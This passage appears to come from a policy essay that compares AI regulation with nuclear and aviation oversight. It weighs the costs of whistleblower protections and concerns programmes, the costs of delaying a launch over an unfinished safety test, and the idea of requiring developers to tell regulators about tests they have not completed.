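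Copying the whole system could do similar damage in AI. It would delay useful medical and scientific work, and small developers would struggle most with the paperwork. A commenter on the 2026 post who had worked on large cloud systems wrote that, beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last and leaves engineers less able to add features or make changes quickly. Rules that seem pointless can also weaken safety, because people learn to ignore them. The 2023 post gives a secondhand example of biology laboratories where staff were supposed to wash their hands for 15 minutes after a spill and thought the rule existed to protect the institution.

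Protection for speaking up and reporting is among the cheaper parts of nuclear and aviation regulation. A ban on retaliation costs a company little unless the company breaks it. Millstone's concerns programme had about 25 staff at its height. If a developer hired as many at $400,000 a year each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The developer might recover some of that money because competitors' warnings would save it from having to discover every fault itself.

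Acting on a concern is the larger cost. If the launch in the invented case were worth $5 million a day, finishing the test would cost about $30 million, and the model might turn out to be fine. A developer that stopped for every doubt would soon fall behind, and its managers would start looking for ways to suppress doubts. This is another reason to reserve automatic delays for a few conditions that everyone agreed on beforehand.

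The cheap practices also succeeded partly because of expensive ones, such as the NRC's inspections. Lawmakers who copied only the protections would probably hear more warnings without being able to make anyone act on them. They could reduce that problem at little cost by requiring a developer to tell a regulator, before launch, about any planned test it had not finished. Someone other than the people who set the launch date would then know that the engineer's test had lasted only four days.
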